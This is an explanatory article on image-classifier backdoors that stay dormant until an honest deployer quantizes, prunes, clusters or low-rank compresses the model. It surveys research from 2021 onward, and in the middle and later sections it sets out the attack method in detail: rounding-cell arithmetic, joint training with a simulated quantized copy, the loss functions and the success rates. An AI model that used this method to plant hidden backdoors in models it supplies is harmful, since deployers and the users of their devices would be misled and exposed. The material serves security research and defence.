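# Backdoors in image classifiers that stay dormant until the model is pruned or quantized

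## Backdoors, model compression and the people who handle a model

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that an attacker has trained into the model. It makes the model give the attacker's chosen label to any picture that contains a certain small pattern, while the model classifies all other pictures accurately. If the backdoor is dormant, the pattern has no effect on the model as released. It starts to work only after someone compresses the model, usually to make it fit on a phone or smaller device. The person who compresses it is typically an honest user who doesn't know about the backdoor.

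Several groups of security researchers built backdoors of this kind in 2021. They used the two most common ways of compressing a network: quantization, which stores its numbers at lower precision, and pruning, which deletes the parts that seem to matter least. Both are routine, and the main machine-learning libraries include tools for them. The person who runs such a tool does nothing unusual, and the tool works as intended.

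### An ordinary backdoor

A network that recognises traffic signs, for example, receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, combines them layer after layer with millions of stored values called weights, and produces a score for each kind of sign. The sign with the highest score is its answer. Training adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels on a large collection of example photographs. Few organisations have the data and computing power to train a network from scratch, so many pay a supplier to do it or download a finished model.

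*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor by stamping a pattern on some of the training images, changing their labels, and training the network on these together with the unaltered images. One street-sign classifier trained this way read a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%.

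*BadNets* explains why this is possible by first imagining two networks side by side, one that reads the sign and one that detects the sticker, with a final layer that lets the second overrule the first. An attacker can't just add a second network, because the customer usually specifies the architecture. But a large network can do both jobs, and training it on the doctored images produces weights that do so. The customer in *BadNets* accepts the model if it scores well enough on a private set of test photographs, but none of them shows the sticker, so the test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

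The 2021 studies use a plainer pattern, a white square a few pixels across. In the sign classifier example, this square would replace the Post-it note as the input trigger.

### Measuring a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of images with the input trigger that receive the attacker's chosen label. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) also reports accuracy on triggered images, the share of images with the white square that still get their correct label. If that figure stays close to clean accuracy, the square is not affecting the model.

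Three collections of images recur in these studies:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten equal classes, such as airplanes.
- GTSRB has more than 50,000 photographs of German traffic signs, of 43 kinds.
- Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a blind guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

Even a harmless model has an attack success rate slightly above zero. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* that every classifier makes some mistakes, and a few of them land on the attacker's label. A CIFAR-10 classifier that is 94% accurate gets 6% of images wrong, and if the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each of those labels gets about 0.67% of the images. Ma and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.63% for a network of almost exactly that accuracy.

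A second, larger effect comes only from which test images are counted. Suppose the attacker's label is "airplane". One in ten CIFAR-10 test images is an airplane, and a harmless model will label it correctly with or without the square. If those images are counted, the model appears to have an attack success rate of about 10%. Tian and colleagues leave out the target class. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, put the square on every test image, and two of their three CIFAR-10 networks accordingly score 9.2% and 11.3% before compression. So 10% in one paper and 0.6% in another can describe the same harmless behaviour. Including the target class adds much less when there are more classes, about half a percent on Tiny ImageNet.

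Including images from the target class also affects accuracy on triggered images. If the target class is "airplane", even a perfect backdoor leaves this accuracy at about 10% on CIFAR-10, because the model still correctly labels airplanes with a white square as "airplane".

### How engineers shrink a model

A full-precision model stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which takes four bytes. Well-known image networks have tens of millions of weights, and every twenty million take up 80 megabytes. According to Ma and colleagues, a trained model can take up a few hundred megabytes, while most small connected devices have only a few megabytes of memory. Microcontrollers, the tiny processors inside appliances and sensors, may also lack the circuitry for floating-point arithmetic, in which case they may only be able to run models that use whole numbers. Phones have more memory,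 but they also run smaller models faster.

Post-training quantization converts a finished model to a coarser number format, usually 8-bit integers, without retraining it. The rule for each number is

q = round(x/s) + z

where x is the original value and q is the integer that replaces it. The scale factor s is the spacing between neighbouring values that the new format can represent. The zero point z is a whole-number shift, useful when the values do not centre on zero. To get back an approximate value, the device computes s × (q − z).

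Suppose the weights in one layer of the sign classifier run from −1.28 to 1.28. Eight bits allow 256 integers, so s is 2.56/256, or 0.01, and z can be 0. A weight of 0.534 becomes 53.4, which rounds to 53 and stands for 0.53 in the compressed model. Every other weight between 0.525 and 0.535 also becomes 53, and that interval is called a rounding cell. Rounding moves no weight inside the range by more than half of s. A dormant backdoor depends on these small errors, which an honest engineer can usually ignore.

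The weights are fixed once training ends, so software can calculate s directly from them. Activations, the internal signals that pass from layer to layer, exist only while the model is processing a picture. To choose a range for them, the deployer runs a set of sample images, called the calibration set, through the model. Tian and colleagues describe using a few thousand images from the training data as common practice. The quantized file is about a quarter of the original size, and Tian and colleagues cite earlier measurements of a two- to threefold speed-up on mobile processors.

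Pruning removes weights instead of rounding them. The simplest method sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. The share of weights removed is called the pruning rate. Removing individual weights does little damage to accuracy, but the zeros stay in tables of the original dimensions, so the network can still need a lot of computation. Removing whole filters makes the network itself smaller. A filter is a small block of weights that the network slides across the picture to detect one feature, such as an edge. Tian and colleagues prune filters in their main experiments, ranking them by the sum of the absolute values of their weights.

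Weight clustering makes many weights share a few values. The method in *Deep Compression* (2015) works on one trained layer at a time. It sorts the layer's n weights into k groups, with k far smaller than n, to minimise the sum of squared distances between each weight and the centre of its group. It then replaces each weight with the centre of its group. As *Compression strategies and space-conscious representations for deep neural networks* (2020) explains, this saves space because the file can store the shared values in a short table and each weight as an index into that table. With 16 groups, an index needs 4 bits where the original weight needed 32.

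*Efficient Neural Networks for Tiny Machine Learning* (2023) treats quantization as a form of the same thing, since rounding also forces many weights onto a common set of values. But the 8-bit format above spaces its values evenly, while clustering puts them where the weights are concentrated.

Engineers often need more than one of these methods. The twenty million weights mentioned earlier still take up 20 megabytes at 8 bits each, too much for a device with a few megabytes of memory. *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists quantization, pruning and clustering together as the ways to fit models onto microcontrollers.

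### Trainer, tester and deployer

Several people handle a model between the supplier and the finished device, and Tian and colleagues divide the work into three roles. The trainer is the attacker, who has full control over the training but none over the compression. The attacker can still often predict how the model will be compressed, because the standard toolkits are public and most people choose among a few popular options.

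The tester runs scanners on the released model, perhaps on behalf of an online repository that publishes models from outside contributors. Scanners are methods that inspect a model or its inputs for signs of a backdoor. The tester sees only the full-precision model and does not know that anyone will compress it.

The deployer downloads the model because the tester approved it, then compresses it. Before putting the compressed model into a product, the deployer checks only that it still classifies ordinary images accurately.

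Tian and colleagues were partly predicting this division of labour. They acknowledge that repositories did not commonly scan contributed models at the time, but they expected the practice to spread. Hong and colleagues assume no tester, only a user who downloads a model and quantizes it. Ma and colleagues have the user both scan and compress the model, but scan only the full-precision version. They give practical reasons for this. Scanners expect 32-bit models, and some need internal quantities that are not readily available from a file in a phone format. A user who makes several compressed versions would also have to scan each one, when a single scan of the original seems sufficient.

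The attack works only if the deployer does not scan the model for backdoors, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a check at the right step would defeat it. They argue that deployers are unlikely to scan, partly because few had reason to think compression could matter and partly because scanning can take a lot of work. One leading scanner first requires its user to train thousands of reference models. This argument is reasonable for a small app developer but less convincing for a car maker.

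### The four conditions

Write f for the released model and f̂ for its compressed copy. Let x be an image with true label y, let x_tr be the same image with the input trigger added, and let t be the attacker's label. Tian and colleagues then state the trainer's goal as four equations that should hold for every image:

f(x) = y, f̂(x) = y, f(x_tr) = y, f̂(x_tr) = t

Ma and colleagues give the same four. For a stop sign they come to this:

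| | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, no square | stop | stop |
| Stop sign with white square | stop | speed limit |

For an ordinary backdoor, both cells of the bottom row would be "speed limit". No real network satisfies the equations for every image, so the experimental results are percentages.

The table also shows why the usual checks miss the problem. The only wrong answer is in the bottom right cell, which nobody in this arrangement checks. An accuracy test on the released model covers the top left cell, the deployer's accuracy test covers the top right, and the tester's scanner searches the bottom left, where there is no wrong label to find. Even if the tester knew about the white square and pasted it onto a thousand stop signs, the released model would label them all correctly. A scanner might still detect some other trace of the unusual training,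 but that would have to be tested by experiment.

The attack requires the model to be compressed once and the input trigger, a white square, to be present in every image the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The compressed model still classifies a stop sign correctly if the trigger is absent. Compression does not activate the backdoor in the original file, so if one company compresses the model and another runs it at full precision, only the first has a working backdoor. The attacker must also find a product that contains the compressed model and get the white square in front of its camera. Tian and colleagues set this part of the problem aside.

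Dormant backdoors need a trigger, unlike other faults that a trainer can hide until the model is compressed. Hong and colleagues also trained models that, once quantized, either lose most of their accuracy on all images or misclassify one particular image. Neither kind needs a trigger such as a white square. The deployer's ordinary accuracy check would expose the first kind at once.

### A forerunner and the papers of 2021

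The idea of a backdoor that the victim unknowingly completes predates the work on compression. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes one that relies on transfer learning, which means retraining the last layers of a large general model for a new task. In one example, the attacker trains a face-recognition model so that a certain tattoo produces the same internal features as Elon Musk's face. The released model has no label for Musk, so a tester can't find a label that the tattoo triggers. If Tesla later adapts the model to recognise its own staff, the retraining adds a label for Musk and connects the tattoo to it, so the model then identifies anyone with the tattoo as Musk.

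That backdoor has the same two-part structure. The victim activates it once, in good faith, and an input trigger sets it off each time after that. But the victim's retraining adds the label, which the released model lacked. With a backdoor activated by compression, the released file already contains everything the backdoor needs. Compression adds no label and need not involve further training.

The first of the compression papers was *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, by Tian and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in April 2021 and covered both quantization and pruning with PyTorch's tools. In August 2021 Ma and colleagues posted a preprint and working code for an attack on TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for phones and small devices. Hong and colleagues, who used their own quantization code, presented their paper at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.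 The fourth paper, *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains*, by Pan, Zhang and colleagues, appeared at a computer-security conference on 6 December 2021.

Tian and colleagues describe the papers by Ma's and Hong's groups as concurrent with their own, and Ma and colleagues note that the first two appeared as preprints before the others. Separate groups using different software got quantization to switch on a backdoor within the same year, which matters more than the order. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) has since extended the idea to low-rank approximation, which compresses a model by replacing one large table of weights with the product of two smaller ones.

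## What the arithmetic of compression shows

Every common compression method throws away information about the weights, so many different full-precision models compress to the same model. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with 10.8 and 11.2, which both round to 11. Nobody who sees only the 11 can tell which number it came from, but a full-precision model that contains 10.8 may behave differently from one that contains 11.2.

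A dishonest trainer can choose a compressed model that has a backdoor, search the full-precision models that compress to it for one that ignores the input trigger, and release that one. Because the deployer's tool applies a fixed, public rule, the trainer can run the same conversion in advance and see exactly what it will produce, which makes the attack easier than it would be with an unpredictable tool.

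Ma and colleagues reported their attack to Google's TensorFlow Lite team. The team confirmed that no change to the toolkit would prevent the attack, because it stems from the general design of post-training quantization.

### Rounding errors that point the same way

In the example layer described earlier, the rounding cell from 0.525 to 0.535 contains about 168,000 32-bit values. The trainer can set the weight to any of them without changing the compressed model, and has a similar choice for almost every other weight in the layer.

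The scale factor must also stay the same, or the cells would move. In the simple version that Tian and colleagues give, it depends only on the largest and smallest weights, so the trainer can keep those two fixed and move all the others within their cells. Ma and colleagues use this in their two-stage training, fixing the scale factor and keeping each weight within half a step of its quantized value.

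A small example with made-up numbers shows how this can hide a backdoor. Suppose the scale factor is 0.1, and four weights of 0.26 each connect the white square to the score for "speed limit". When the square is in the picture, each weight receives an input of 1, so together they give "speed limit" a score of 1.04. The score for "stop" is 1.1, so the model correctly outputs "stop".

Quantization rounds each 0.26 to 0.3, which raises the score for "speed limit" to 1.2. The example assumes that the weights behind "stop" are already multiples of 0.1, so that score stays at 1.1 and the model now gives the wrong answer. If the picture has no square, the four weights receive inputs of 0 and contribute nothing before or after quantization.

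Rounding moved each weight by only 0.04, less than the 0.05 it can cause at this scale. The answer changed because all four errors had the same sign. The arrangement is also easy to disrupt because 0.26 is only 0.01 above the edge of its rounding cell, which is why random noise can work as a remedy.

With more weights, the direction of the errors matters far more. Take 1,000 weights that each receive an input of 1, again with a scale factor of 0.1. If every rounding error is close to 0.05 and they all point the same way, the score changes by almost 50. If the errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, most of them cancel. The standard deviation of their sum is

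s × √(n/12) = 0.1 × √(1000/12) ≈ 0.91

where s is the scale factor and n is the number of weights. A score that honest rounding would typically shift by about 1 can therefore shift by 50 if someone has arranged the weights. The ratio of the two figures is √(3n), so it grows with the size of the layer. In ResNet-18, a widely used image network with 18 layers, the largest filters add up 4,608 products at a time, which makes the ratio about 118. An attacker doesn't need anything close to the maximum. In the example with 1,000 weights, an average error of just 0.005 in one direction already adds up to 5, more than five standard deviations.

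Real networks are also sensitive to the direction of rounding. In *Up or Down?*, Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020) quantized only the first layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to 4 bits. Rounding each weight to the nearest value gave an accuracy of 52.29%. Rounding every weight up or every weight down gave 0.10%, no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then made 100 versions by rounding each weight up or down at random. These averaged 52.06%, and 48 of them beat rounding to nearest.

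The collapse from rounding every weight up is more likely due to the errors' shared direction than to their size, though size could explain part of it. This holds at least at 4 bits, where the steps are about sixteen times as wide as at 8 bits. If the weights are spread evenly between the available values, random rounding has twice the mean squared error of rounding to nearest, yet it barely reduced accuracy on average. Rounding everything up only doubles the error again.

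Nagel and colleagues explain the effect with an approximation. In a fully trained network, a set of small weight changes Δw raises the loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimise, by about ½ΔwᵀHΔw. Here H is a table of second derivatives, which describes how the changes interact. In their example with two weights, the increase is proportional to

Δw₁² + Δw₂² + Δw₁Δw₂

This comes to 0.0075 if both errors are 0.05, but only 0.0025 if one is 0.05 and the other is −0.05. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) notes that rounding to nearest gives the smallest mean squared error for a given set of available values, but mean squared error leaves out the last term.

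Hong and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get a large effect from quantization without training a network for it. They added random noise to 40 copies of AlexNet, an older image network, matching the noise to the statistics of one of their own attacks. Quantization then lowered these networks' accuracy by 0 to 13 percentage points. In another 40 networks with ordinary backdoors, quantization changed the attack success rate by only about 9.6 points on average. The effect was much larger when they trained a ResNet-18 to fail when quantized. Its accuracy fell from 93.2% to 10.0% at 8 bits, which is chance level on CIFAR-10, while an untouched ResNet-18 stayed at 93.6%.

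A dishonest quantizer can also use rounding errors to insert a backdoor. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025), the attacker starts from a finished model and chooses whether to round each weight up or down. With a dormant backdoor, the deployer always rounds to the nearest value, and the trainer gets a similar result by choosing where each weight sits within the range that rounds to the same value.

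### Pruning and clustering

If a weight is small enough for the pruning tool to delete, its exact value has no effect on the pruned model. A trainer can therefore use such weights to suppress a backdoor until the model is pruned.

Suppose two filters respond to the white square. One adds 0.9 to the score for the attacker's label and the other subtracts 0.6, which leaves 0.3. The attacker's label wins only if this total exceeds 0.5, so the square has no effect on the answer. Pruning removes the second filter because its weights are small, which raises the total to 0.9 and activates the backdoor.

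A filter with small weights can have a large effect because its rank depends only on its own weights, while its influence also depends on the layers that follow. If the filter outputs 0.1 and the next layer multiplies that by −6, the filter subtracts 0.6 from the score. In an honestly trained network, small weights are a reasonable sign that a filter doesn't matter much, but a trainer who knows about the ranking can build a filter that has small weights and still matters.

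In weight clustering, the value that replaces a weight depends on the other weights in its group. Suppose two weights of 0.26 respond to the white square, and two unrelated weights are 0.34. The clustering tool puts all four in one group and replaces each with the average, 0.30. The square's score, which is the sum of its two weights, rises from 0.52 to 0.60. If the model outputs the attacker's label once that score reaches 0.55, clustering activates the backdoor.

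Clustering, unlike rounding, always makes the changes within a group add up to zero, because the centre of the group is the average of its members. The two trigger weights gained a total of 0.08, and the other two lost 0.08. An ordinary image that sends equal inputs to all four weights therefore gets the same total as before, 1.20. The trainer has to choose both the trigger weights and the weights grouped with them, and must predict how the tool will form the groups.

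### Why pruning may leave an attacker more room

Tian and colleagues argue that pruning is easier to exploit than 8-bit quantization, because pruning deletes weights while quantization keeps a close approximation of each one. In a layer with a scale factor of 0.01, rounding moves a weight by at most 0.005. Deleting a weight of 0.1 moves it by 0.1, twenty times as far.

Rounding also makes training harder. To train a network, software calculates how much a tiny change in each weight would change the loss (the slope) and adjusts the weights accordingly. But a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Trainers get around this by ignoring the rounding step when they calculate slopes, a method known as the straight-through estimator. The resulting slopes are only approximate, which makes it harder to place millions of weights precisely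 within their cells.

Tian and colleagues offer this argument to explain why a stealthier version of their attack did less well with quantization, and they cite their uneven results as support. For VGG-16, another common image network, the quantized CIFAR-10 models had a mean attack success rate of 89.7%, a standard deviation of 29.9 and a median of 99.8%. Most attempts worked almost perfectly, and a few went badly wrong. This pattern is consistent with a search that sometimes fails, but it doesn't directly test how much room each method leaves.

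The comparison also depends on the pruning rate. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, while pruning removes only some, starting with the smallest. If the weights in the example layer were spread evenly between −1.28 and 1.28, pruning fewer than about 2.5% of them would change the layer less, in total, than 8-bit rounding. Deployers normally prune far more than that, so the argument probably holds at the rates they use.

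### How much compression is too little

Compression can't activate a dormant backdoor if it changes the weights too little to alter any of the classifier's answers. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) calculates how large the change has to be to alter an answer.

They start from the margin, written γ, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The model gives the wrong answer once the margin falls below zero. The size of a weight change, written ‖Δθ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the individual weights. For a particular image, L is the most that the scores can change for each unit of change in the weights. Compression can alter the answer for that image only if

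γ ≤ √2 × L × ‖Δθ‖

The vector of scores can move by at most L × ‖Δθ‖. The margin is the gap between two of those scores. For a given total movement, it shrinks most when the correct label's score falls and its rival's rises by the same amount, which gives the factor of √2. If the margin is larger than the right-hand side, no change of that size can alter the answer, even if the trainer designed the model to make it happen.

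In the earlier example with 1,000 weights, L is √1000, or about 31.6, when every input is 1. Rounding can move the weights by at most 0.05 × √1000, or about 1.58. The product is 50, the same worst case as before for a single score. For ordinary rounding, the formula gives about 29, although the real change would typically be around 1. The formula assumes that the weights move in the worst possible direction, so it can show that a given amount of compression is too small to activate a backdoor, but not that a larger amount will activate one.

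Evans and Tanner tried the bound on a ResNet-18 that they had trained to switch on a backdoor when pruned. They took one image, which had a margin of 2.55 at full precision, and raised the pruning rate step by step:

| Pruning rate | Largest possible change in margin | Actual margin after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 |

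At 10%, the largest possible change is smaller than the margin, so the bound rules out a wrong answer. From 11% upwards, it no longer does. The bound was correct but conservative for this image, since the answer didn't change until 17%, when the bound was already more than 28 times the original margin.

Evans and Tanner call this threshold provable under their assumptions, but one of those assumptions is hard to satisfy. The theorem requires a value of L that holds for every weight setting the compression might reach. For a network with millions of weights, they estimated L from tiny changes around the released model. If the scores become more sensitive further away, the true L is higher than the estimate. The calculation also has to be repeated for each image, so a safe result for one stop sign doesn't cover another. A deployer who doesn't know the input trigger can't run the calculation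 on images that contain it.

A second theorem gives the exact size of the smallest change to a single layer that would produce a chosen set of scores. For one image it is

‖δ‖ / ‖z‖

where z is the set of signals entering the layer and δ is the change needed in the signals leaving it. The stronger the incoming signals, the less the weights need to move. A trigger that produces strong signals inside the network therefore needs less help from compression.

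Calculating δ exactly requires tracing the chosen scores back through all the later layers, so those layers must be reversible, at least for small changes. Many parts of image networks aren't reversible. ReLU, a common operation, replaces every negative signal with zero, and pooling merges neighbouring signals into one. In such networks the formula may give a change that works but isn't the smallest.

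The formula held in a network that met the conditions, a five-layer model that sorts points on a plane into four classes. Evans and Tanner trained one layer at a time to change the answer for a single point while moving the weights as little as possible. No successful change was smaller than the theory allowed, and the closest was 0.110, against a minimum of 0.104. They also proved that spreading a change over several layers never increases the total needed and may reduce it. This helps the attacker, since compression tools usually alter many layers at once.

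### Why clean accuracy hardly moves

A deployer would notice if compression damaged ordinary performance, so the errors must affect triggered images and leave the others alone. Consider the weights behind one score. Let e be the list of errors that compression introduces into them, x the signals that an ordinary image sends to them, and d the extra signals from the white square. Multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results, written e·x, gives the change in the score:

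- for an ordinary image, e·x
- for the same image with the white square, e·x + e·d

The trainer wants e·x to be close to zero for all ordinary images and e·d to be large. Both are possible if the square produces a pattern of signals that ordinary images rarely produce. The four-weight example was the simplest case, because its weights received no signal unless the square was present.

Small leftover changes in the model's scores for ordinary images seldom affect accuracy, which depends only on which label scores highest. The trainer also checks the compressed model's answers to ordinary images throughout training, because getting them right is one of the four conditions. In the quantization experiments by Tian and colleagues, compressing the backdoored models lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

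Evans and Tanner measured this separation in experiments with low-rank approximation. The final layer of a CIFAR-10 network is a table of weights with ten rows, one for each label. Such a table can be written as the sum of at most ten simple patterns, and low-rank approximation keeps only the strongest ones. Evans and Tanner trained a ResNet-18 to activate its backdoor when the layer was compressed this way. Dropping the two weakest patterns raised the attack success rate from 10.0% to 98.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 93.3%.

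They then dropped patterns and measured the effect on one ordinary image and one triggered image. Dropping only the weakest pattern cut the ordinary image's margin by 4.34, from 19.24 to 14.90, so the answer stayed the same. It cut the triggered image's margin by 16.74, from 8.21 to −8.53, which changed the answer. The weakest pattern had been suppressing the backdoor, much like the small filter in the pruning example.

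Splitting the layer into its six strongest patterns and the rest showed the same difference across 50,000 images. On ordinary images, about 67% of the layer's output, measured by its squared size, came from the strong patterns that compression would keep, while on triggered images about 58% came from the weak patterns that it would discard.

These experiments are clearer evidence of the mechanism than of a practical danger. On Tiny ImageNet, Evans and Tanner activated a backdoor in ResNet-18 by keeping 190 of the final layer's 200 patterns. That layer normally has 102,400 weights (200 × 512), but storing 190 patterns as two smaller tables takes 135,280 numbers, so a deployer would end up with a bigger file. But the backdoor also survived stronger compression. With 100 patterns, which take 71,200 numbers, the attack success rate was still 99.3%, and clean accuracy was 55.6% instead of 58.3%.

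### Training still has to find the right weights

The many-to-one argument shows that a trainer has an enormous number of full-precision models to choose from, but not that any of them meets all four conditions on thousands of different images, or that training can find one that does. The worked examples avoid this problem by using a few weights for a single purpose. In a real network, the same weights help to classify both ordinary and triggered images, and later layers can amplify or cancel an error.

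Evans and Tanner's own quantization experiments show how much this matters. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 to keep the backdoor dormant at 32 bits and activate it at both 8 and 4 bits. The average attack success rates over repeated runs were:

| Network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 14.76% | 91.78% | 78.16% |
| MobileNetV2 | 11.02% | 85.70% | 88.73% |
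| ResNet-18 | 24.43% | 99.55% | 99.95% |
| VGG-16 | 12.78% | 12.80% | 90.28% |

These figures suggest that the count includes images from the target class, in which case a harmless network would score about 10%. ResNet-18's backdoor was therefore not fully dormant at 32 bits. VGG-16's backdoor stayed dormant at 8 bits, even though the training was meant to activate it there, and became active only at 4 bits. On Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16's backdoor did activate at 8 bits, with an average attack success rate of 73.39%, but results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 47.54 points).

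Evans and Tanner suggest that the networks may have learned the trigger better on Tiny ImageNet because it has about twice as many training images, but they didn't test this. The failure on CIFAR-10 could mean that 8-bit rounding errors were too small for this network, or that the training didn't arrange them well enough. The second explanation is more likely, since Tian and colleagues got the backdoor in a version of VGG-16 to activate at 8 bits on CIFAR-10.

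## Controlled experiments with joint training for quantization

Hong et al. and Tian et al. both used joint training to search for suitable weights. During training, the trainer makes a quantized copy of the network and trains the two versions together to meet the four conditions for a dormant backdoor. The method adapts quantization-aware training, a legitimate technique in which engineers simulate rounding during training so that the network loses less accuracy when they later quantize it.

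One step of joint training goes like this:

1. The trainer takes a batch of labelled pictures and makes a second set with the white square pasted on.
2. Software rounds the current weights to values that the 8-bit format can represent. The rounded weights form a simulated quantized copy, still stored as 32-bit numbers so that ordinary training software can run it.
3. Both versions classify the pictures, and each answer receives a penalty that depends on how far it is from the one the attacker wants.
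4. The software adds up the penalties, calculates how each full-precision weight should change to lower the total, and changes it slightly.

The next step makes a new copy from the adjusted weights. The trainer releases only the full-precision model.

The usual penalty is cross-entropy, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the wanted label. The penalty is about 0.05 when p is 0.95 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Suppose that at the start both versions give "stop" a probability of 0.95 and "speed limit" a probability of 0.01 for every stop sign. Three of the four outputs are already right, and each has a penalty of 0.05. The fourth, the copy's output for the sign with the square, has a penalty of 4.6, so training pushes the weights towards "speed limit" whenever the square appears.

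But the two versions have almost the same weights. If the full-precision model also starts to output "speed limit", its penalty rises and the total hardly falls. The total can become small only if training finds weights whose rounding errors make the two versions behave differently.

### Calculating slopes through a rounding step

The zero slopes described earlier cause a problem in the fourth step. Suppose the scale factor is 0.1 and a weight that connects the square to "speed limit" is 0.24, which rounds to 0.2. The attacker would prefer 0.3. But raising the weight to 0.241 doesn't change the quantized copy, so the slope of the copy's penalty is zero and training can't use it to adjust the weight.

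The straight-through estimator still uses the rounded weight to calculate the copy's answers, but when calculating slopes it treats an increase of 0.001 in the original weight as an increase of 0.001 in the rounded one. Training therefore keeps increasing the weight, and once it passes 0.25, its rounded value jumps to 0.3.

Meanwhile, the penalties on the full-precision model push the same weight down, because a lower value weakens the square's effect in that model. In this simplified case, the weight ends up just above 0.25, the lowest value that still rounds to 0.3. Training can produce weights like the 0.26 in the earlier example this way.

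Inside a rounding cell, the estimated slopes include an effect that doesn't exist, and at the edge of the cell they treat a jump of 0.1 as a tiny change. A weight near an edge can therefore flip back and forth from one step to the next.

Tian and colleagues found that the attack sometimes worked better when training simulated only part of the quantization, even though their deployer always quantizes every layer. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 42.3% when they rounded every layer during training, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points, and 99.1% when they rounded only part of the network. Partial rounding also improved the attack on MobileNet for both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, while ResNet-18 on GTSRB did equally well either way. This is surprising because a more faithful simulation should help, if anything. Rounding more layers may do worse because the errors in the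 slopes build up.

### Two versions of the loss

Tian and colleagues turn the four conditions for a dormant backdoor into four penalties. Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the penalty on model f when it should give image x the label y. The full-precision model's part of the loss is

(1 − β) × ℓ(f(x), y) + β × ℓ(f(x_tr), y)

and the quantized copy's part is

(1 − γ) × ℓ(f̂(x), y) + γ × ℓ(f̂(x_tr), t)

The total is the first part plus α times the second. The numbers β and γ weight the triggered images relative to ordinary ones, and α weights the copy relative to the released model. In the quantization experiments, all four penalties had equal weight.

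The loss that Hong and colleagues use for their backdoor has only three kinds of penalty:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × Σ [α × ℓ(f(x_tr), y) + β × ℓ(f̂_b(x_tr), t)]

The sum runs over several bit-widths b, and f̂_b is the copy quantized to b bits, so one released model can carry a backdoor that affects deployers who choose different bit-widths. The trainer sets the weights α, β and λ, which are unrelated to the ones above.

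This loss does not penalize the quantized copy's mistakes on ordinary images. The copy stays accurate only because its weights are close to those of an accurate model, which may be why it does slightly worse. Hong's backdoored ResNet-18 fell from 93.3% to 91.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, while one without a backdoor stayed at 93.6%. With the four-part loss, accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. A deployer who compared accuracy before and after quantization might notice a two-point drop but would have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

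Tian and colleagues also designed a stealthier version, called the distilled attack, which changes only the full-precision part of the loss. The trainer first trains a clean model, then trains the backdoored model to match its full list of probabilities instead of just the correct label. If the clean model gives a picture 90% for "stop" and 7% for "no entry", the backdoored model should do the same. The training also includes pictures altered to make the two models' outputs differ as much as possible. The released model should then resemble a clean one in its probabilities as well as its predicted labels.

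### Results at 8 and 4 bits

Hong and colleagues first trained four kinds of network normally and then retrained them with their loss. The input trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, 4 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and 8 on Tiny ImageNet. The attack success rates were:

| Network | CIFAR-10, 32 bits | CIFAR-10, 8 bits | CIFAR-10, 4 bits | Tiny ImageNet, 32 bits | Tiny ImageNet, 8 bits | Tiny ImageNet, 4 bits |
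|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 9.6% | 95.9% | 94.2% | 0.5% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| VGG-16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% | 0.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% | 22.1% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 0.4% | 96.8% | 97.1% |

A harmless network would classify 10% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet images with the square as the attacker's label. By that standard, six of the eight backdoors were dormant at full precision. The backdoor in ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet was not, since the network already classified more than a fifth of the images with the square as the attacker's label.

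VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 failed in both respects at 8 bits. Training left a weak backdoor in the released model, and quantization barely changed it.

The two attacks by Hong and colleagues that need no trigger suggest that 8-bit rounding errors are large enough to change VGG-16's behaviour. Joint training can be used for any goal that the trainer can express as a penalty on the quantized copy. Training to ruin the network's accuracy lowered it from 82.5% to 19.4% at 8 bits, and training to misclassify one chosen image worked for all ten images they tried. MobileNetV2, whose backdoor activated easily at 8 bits, misclassified only one of its ten chosen images as intended. So the difficulty depends on the combination of network and goal, and a failed backdoor doesn't mean that the network is safe to quantize.

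Tian and colleagues did get a VGG-16 backdoor to activate at 8 bits on CIFAR-10, but it is hard to say which difference from Hong's setup mattered. Their clean VGG-16 was 92.9% accurate and Hong's was 84.5%, so the networks were not equivalent. Tian and colleagues also used a different loss and different quantization software.

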